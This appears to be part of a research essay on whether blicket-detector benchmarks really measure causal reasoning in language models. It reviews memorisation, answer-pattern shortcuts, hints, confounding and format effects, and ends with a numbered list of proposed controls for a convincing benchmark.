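*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Scores on different tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Nobody appears to have run either check across the blicket tests, partly because the same model rarely takes more than one of them. The limited evidence counts against a single score for "causal reasoning". GPT-4o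 chose tests well but misread the results on AND machines, while DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite.

### Counting and answer patterns

Counting co-occurrences is the easiest alternative explanation for a high score to rule out. This strategy fails almost completely on ACRE's screening-off and backward-blocking questions, so separate scores for those two types are enough to show whether a model relies on it.

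*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models for explaining away, which means judging one possible cause of an observed effect less likely after learning that another is present. A learner who tracks only which things occur together will judge the first cause more likely. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro made that mistake. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus lowered their estimates, by more than the human participants did, so tracking what occurs together can't explain their answers.

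The models' answers varied more than people's when the subject changed between weather, economics and sociology, even though the causal structure stayed the same. A benchmark that always uses the same subject would not detect this.

A system can also score above chance by using regular patterns in the answers. The standard control is to ask the questions without the evidence and measure how far above chance the system still scores. Geirhos and colleagues mention a model that answered questions about a film without being shown it.

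Interactive tests have such patterns too. In the game that Samiei and colleagues gave to language models, exactly two of the four objects were always nexioms, their word for blickets. A player who knew this and guessed would get the right pair 1 time in 6, the right rule 1 time in 2, and both right 1 time in 12, or about 8 percent of the time. Deepseek-chat's success rate on AND machines was lower, at 4 percent. If any set of objects could be the nexioms, a guesser would get both right only 1 time in 32.

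### Remembering the experiment

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from well-known experiments. In the blicket problem, object A turned the machine on and object B didn't. GPT-3 answered that A was a blicket and B wasn't, and explained that B hadn't turned the machine on when it was placed there alone. It got six problems right, and on the other six it made errors that people also make.

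Small changes then produced much stranger answers. In one problem, GPT-3 had to choose which of four cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. It correctly chose A and 7 when the cards were in the order A, K, 4, 7, but chose A and K when the order was 4, 7, A, K.

Binz and Schulz also took a problem about deadly pills that GPT-3 had solved and rewrote it to be about a box that makes a sound. A green object set off the box and a yellow one didn't. For a case with both objects, GPT-3 wrongly answered that the box would not have made the sound without the yellow one. It then answered that green alone would make the sound, and finally that it wouldn't, although the last question was leading. Binz and Schulz concluded that the original problems might have been in GPT-3's training data.

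A few altered problems are weak evidence, and GPT-3 is long out of date, but later researchers have repeated the test on a larger scale. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that keep the familiar form but have different answers. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, where they often gave the original puzzle's solution.

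Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, ran a similar test on more recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4. When they disguised famous probability paradoxes, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on average. One of their problems alters the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and sheep are behind the other two. You pick a door, the host opens another that hides a sheep, and switching doors wins the car two times in three.

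In the altered version, you want one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and you see the ordinary one. If your door hides the billionaire's sheep, the host was certain to show you the ordinary one. If your door hides the car, he would have shown it only half the time. Your door can't hide the ordinary sheep, because you are looking at it. The probability that you already have the right door is therefore

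1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3,

and you should stay. Several models answered "switch".

Avena and colleagues add that some of the stronger models recognised the original problems despite the disguise. Blicket researchers have mostly just changed the word. "Nexiom" and "Zerpda" prevent a match on "blicket", but the prompt still describes a machine, some objects and a hidden rule about which of them switch it on. A model that has read about the experiments could easily recognise them too.

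A model can recognise an experiment without copying its answer, though. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 problems about what people believe, modelled on altered problems that GPT-3 had failed. Claude, with its reasoning switched on, got full marks on ten and zero on four. In one of the four, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. A flower on a chest is in plain view, so Adu should see at once that it has gone. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

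De Haan and colleagues think Claude had trouble picturing the scene, although this looks like a remembered answer. The word "classic" in a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it remembered the answer. They point out that models also did well on other kinds of problem where recognising the classic test wouldn't have been enough.

A better control for blicket tests would keep the demonstrations but add a fact that changes the correct answer. Suppose a machine lights up whenever at least one blicket is on it. It lights up for A alone and for A and B together, but not for B alone, so B isn't a blicket. If someone had unplugged the machine while B was on it alone, B's status would be undetermined, because A is enough to explain the light when both were on. A model that repeats the published answer will still write that B isn't a blicket. No published blicket test appears to include problems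 like this.

### Help from the prompt, and practice

Samiei and colleagues named the two possible rules only after asking about the objects, so seeing the rules could not help with that question. If the models got their questions in the same order as the people, GPT-5 found both objects on at least 22 of 24 AND machines without a hint that two might be necessary. That is better evidence that a strong model can think of an AND rule unaided than Sonnet 4.5's perfect score is.

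*ICE CREAM DOESN'T CAUSE DROWNING* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of hints more finely, using five versions of each question about cause and effect. The easiest version names the confounder and gives the method for adjusting for it, and the hardest gives no hints. Versions of a blicket benchmark could likewise range from a full list of rules to a bare description of the machine.

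A test could also include a misleading hint. Avena and colleagues added another model's mistaken solution to their probability problems. Every model became less accurate, with an average drop of 34 percent relative to the same problems without the hint. In a blicket test, the hint could be that an AND machine follows an OR rule, and the test would measure whether the model abandons that rule when the evidence contradicts it.

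Practice is harder to control. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and note that newly generated puzzles can keep a benchmark from becoming outdated. But new puzzles don't stop a model from practising the format. The generator for the written ACRE puzzles is public, so anyone can produce as much practice material as they like. Outsiders usually can't find out whether a leading model has had such practice.

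The remedy is to test on problems the practice didn't cover. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* cites a 2024 study of Corr2Cause, a benchmark for inferring causes from correlations. Seventeen models, including GPT-4, scored near chance. Models trained on the benchmark failed to generalise when the distribution of questions changed.

Jhaveri and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained models on number rules, and the models got better both at blicket puzzles and at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. A routine specific to blicket puzzles can't explain these improvements.

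### Is it just a logic puzzle?

Even if a model passed all these controls, a sceptic could say that it had only crossed possibilities off a list. The following puzzle has the same structure as the first example with objects P, Q, R and S, but the letters stand for hidden whole numbers.

1. P × Q is even.
2. Q is odd.
3. P × R × S is even.

Which of the four numbers are even? A product is even if at least one of its factors is even, just as an OR machine lights up if at least one blicket is on it. So P must be even, Q is odd, and R and S could be either. These answers match those for the machine, but the number puzzle involves no causation. The task of making the music stop also has a counterpart, which is choosing a factor to remove so that a product becomes odd.

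One reply is that psychologists credit children with causal learning on the same evidence. If process of elimination doesn't count as causal reasoning in a model, it shouldn't count in a four-year-old either, since the Bayesian account describes children as doing much the same thing with probabilities.

This reply is right that a double standard would be unfair, but the evidence for causal reasoning in children includes more than their answers to the puzzles. They also act on a real machine, apply a newly learned rule to new objects, and play longer with a toy when the evidence about it is confounded. Researchers still disagree about how often children merely count. The comparison with children supports crediting a model with the same ability if the evidence about it is equally broad.

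The interactive tests measure something that the written records can't, and another reply is that they measure the ability to choose interventions, which is part of causal competence. Choosing informative questions is necessary for experimenting on causes, but it is useful for many other things too. For example, a player of the number puzzle who could choose which product to ask about would look for the question that split the remaining possibilities most evenly.

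Stained fingers illustrate the difference between seeing and doing, because they predict lung cancer but don't cause it. The number puzzle has no equivalent of this difference. Questions about it are specifically causal, and the standard blicket tests don't include them.

### Hidden common causes

In this invented example of Simpson's paradox, a treatment looks helpful overall but does harm in every group. The table shows how many patients recovered.

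| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Old | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

Age is a confounder because young patients are more likely both to get the treatment and to recover. To find out what would happen if doctors treated everyone, we take the recovery rate in each age group and weight it by that group's share of all patients:

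Pr(recovery | do(treat)) = Σ Pr(recovery | treated, age) × Pr(age).

The "do" means setting the treatment instead of observing it. Half the patients are young, so the recovery rate if everyone is treated is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The same calculation with no one treated gives 0.6. Observed recovery is 38 percentage points higher among treated patients, but treating everyone would lower recovery by 10 points.

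Someone chooses every object that goes on a blicket machine, so watching what happens leads to the same conclusion as placing the objects yourself. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a model could interpret the table above correctly.

Binz and Schulz tested this difference with a story about wine casks. They gave GPT-3 records of 20 casks that might contain substances A, B and C, along with a statement that A tends to produce both B and C. They then asked it to estimate how many of 20 new casks would contain C. Finding B in a cask makes C more likely because it suggests that A is there too, but adding B by hand gives no evidence about A.

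GPT-3's estimates for casks with B added by hand were correct. Binz and Schulz then changed the story so that B produces A, which produces C. Adding B by hand should now affect the estimates as much as finding it already in the cask, but GPT-3 gave the same estimates as before. This suggests that its correct answers to the first story were probably an accident.

Du and colleagues cover confounding more thoroughly. Their benchmark has 75 questions, each with a simulated dataset of more than 500 cases, and includes Simpson's paradox. In a separate demonstration, they gave three models data about a drink that either improved or harmed health, and called it either HealthPlus or UltraSugar, making four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases, regardless of the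 name or the data. Du and colleagues present the results as a bias towards brand names, which fits only the first two models. Each model was right in two of the four cases, the average expected from guessing.

All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The models in the main benchmark also did much better when they could write and run code, as current models routinely do. These results show how to test for confounding, but they are a poor guide to how well today's best models would do.

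A blicket test could easily include a common cause. Suppose a machine lights up on cold mornings, whatever is on it, and the assistant who keeps its log tends to put the red cube on it when it is cold. The log will show the machine lighting up more often with the red cube on it. The model is given the log, which doesn't mention the temperature, and must answer whether putting the cube on the machine would light it, or answer that it can't tell. If the model can then run a few tests on randomly chosen mornings, its choice of tests will also show whether it accounted for a possible cause missing from the log.

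### Failures that hide an ability

Tests can also miss an ability that is there. Adults who ran their own tests on AND machines did better than experiments in which adults only watched had suggested. GPT-4o, by contrast, did better with evidence from a near-optimal program than with evidence it gathered itself. A benchmark that uses only one of these conditions may therefore underrate either people or models.

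Answer formats cause similar trouble. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 percent of benchmarks require a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Jain and Rappazzo, for example, printed the garbled answer "offetermined". Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. A format can also make a test too easy. Avena and colleagues found that models did better on multiple-choice versions of their problems, and they suggest that seeing the right option gave the models a clue about how to proceed.

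*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) recommends checking parallel-forms reliability, which is whether a system scores about the same on differently worded versions of one test. If a system's score on a blicket test changes a lot when "lights up" is replaced with "turns on", neither score is very reliable.

Follow-up questions can reveal a hidden ability, but they can also give away the answer. In one problem from de Haan and colleagues, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it. Claude, with its reasoning switched off, answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it replied that they were right to question this and changed its answer. Claude may have been able to solve the problem all along, or it may have taken the question as a sign that it had made a mistake.

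*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim in the 1970s. When Terrace reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Researchers testing a language model can guard against this problem simply by asking the same follow-up question after every answer, right or wrong.

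### Passing on knowledge or finding it out

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argue that language models, like writing, printing and libraries, pass on what people have discovered but don't discover anything themselves. Children, by contrast, find out new things by acting on the world and checking their ideas against the results.

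Part of their evidence came from a task about unusual uses for tools. To draw a circle without a compass, for instance, you could trace the bottom of a teapot, although a ruler is more closely associated with drawing. Children and adults were good at choosing useful objects like the teapot, but the models of the time were better at picking associated objects like the ruler than useful ones.

Binz and Schulz had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-3 a year earlier. In a gambling task with two options, people tend to try the less familiar option more often when they have many choices left, because what they learn will be useful later. GPT-3 didn't do this and tended to repeat whichever option it had already seen more often. Binz and Schulz suggested that a model can hardly learn about interventions from passive exposure to text and would need to interact with the world.

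Later results contradict the strong version of this view. GPT-5 had to run tests to find out which two of four objects operate a particular nexiom machine, because nobody had written the answer down for it to learn in training. Samiei and colleagues, who include Yiu and Gopnik, also report that GPT-5 changed how many objects it tested at once as its uncertainty changed, and that this partly matched what people did. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained purely by imitation are further evidence that a system can learn to experiment from records of someone else's experiments.

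A weaker version of the argument still holds. Human writing may have supplied the method, including the advice to try objects singly and then in pairs, and the idea that a machine might need two objects at once. The model would then be discovering facts about one machine with methods it didn't invent. But most adults also learned how to experiment from other people, so this alone doesn't distinguish models from people. A more useful question is whether a model can think of a kind of rule it hasn't read about. The language models that Qin and colleagues tested on locked boxes didn't get beyond simple matches. Researchers could test newer models with a machine that lights up when the number of blickets on it equals the number of cubes.

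Looking inside a model might help separate these explanations, but no published study appears to have done so on a blicket task. Researchers could check whether the numbers a network computes while reading the trials record which objects might still be blickets. They could then alter that record, for example by changing one object from "ruled out" to "possible", and see whether the answer changed to match. A model that only matched the question to a familiar layout should have no such record to alter. If the answer did change to match, that would show that the model keeps track of the possibilities, though it could do the same for the puzzle about even and odd numbers.

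### Controls for a convincing benchmark

1. **Simple rivals.** Publish separate scores for each type of inference, next to those of a program that only counts and a program that sees the questions without the evidence. Let the number of blickets vary.
2. **Altered puzzles.** Include versions in which the published answer is wrong, such as the one with the unplugged machine, and versions with no machine or lights at all.
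3. **Graded hints.** Run the same machines with no rules named, with the correct list of rules, and with a misleading suggestion.
4. **Unpractised rules.** If a model has trained on OR machines, test it on AND machines. If its training is unknown, add rules that don't appear in earlier blicket studies.
5. **Given and chosen evidence.** Give each system finished records as well as machines it can test itself, and measure how much its accuracy drops when random tests replace its own.
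6. **A hidden common cause.** Include problems where seeing and doing have different answers, and present the same data with two causal stories.
7. **Fair wording and scoring.** Use several equivalent wordings, check separately that the system can produce the answer format, and ask any follow-up question after every answer.
8. **Enough different machines.** Even if GPT-5's 24 AND trials had been independent, 22 successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 74 to 98 percent, and repeating the same arrangements adds further uncertainty.
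9. **Several tests for the same systems.** Give the same models, and people where possible, more than one causal test and at least one non-causal puzzle with the same logic, such as the one about even and odd numbers. If the scores on the causal tests go together no more closely than they go with the score on the number puzzle, the benchmark is probably measuring general skill at elimination.
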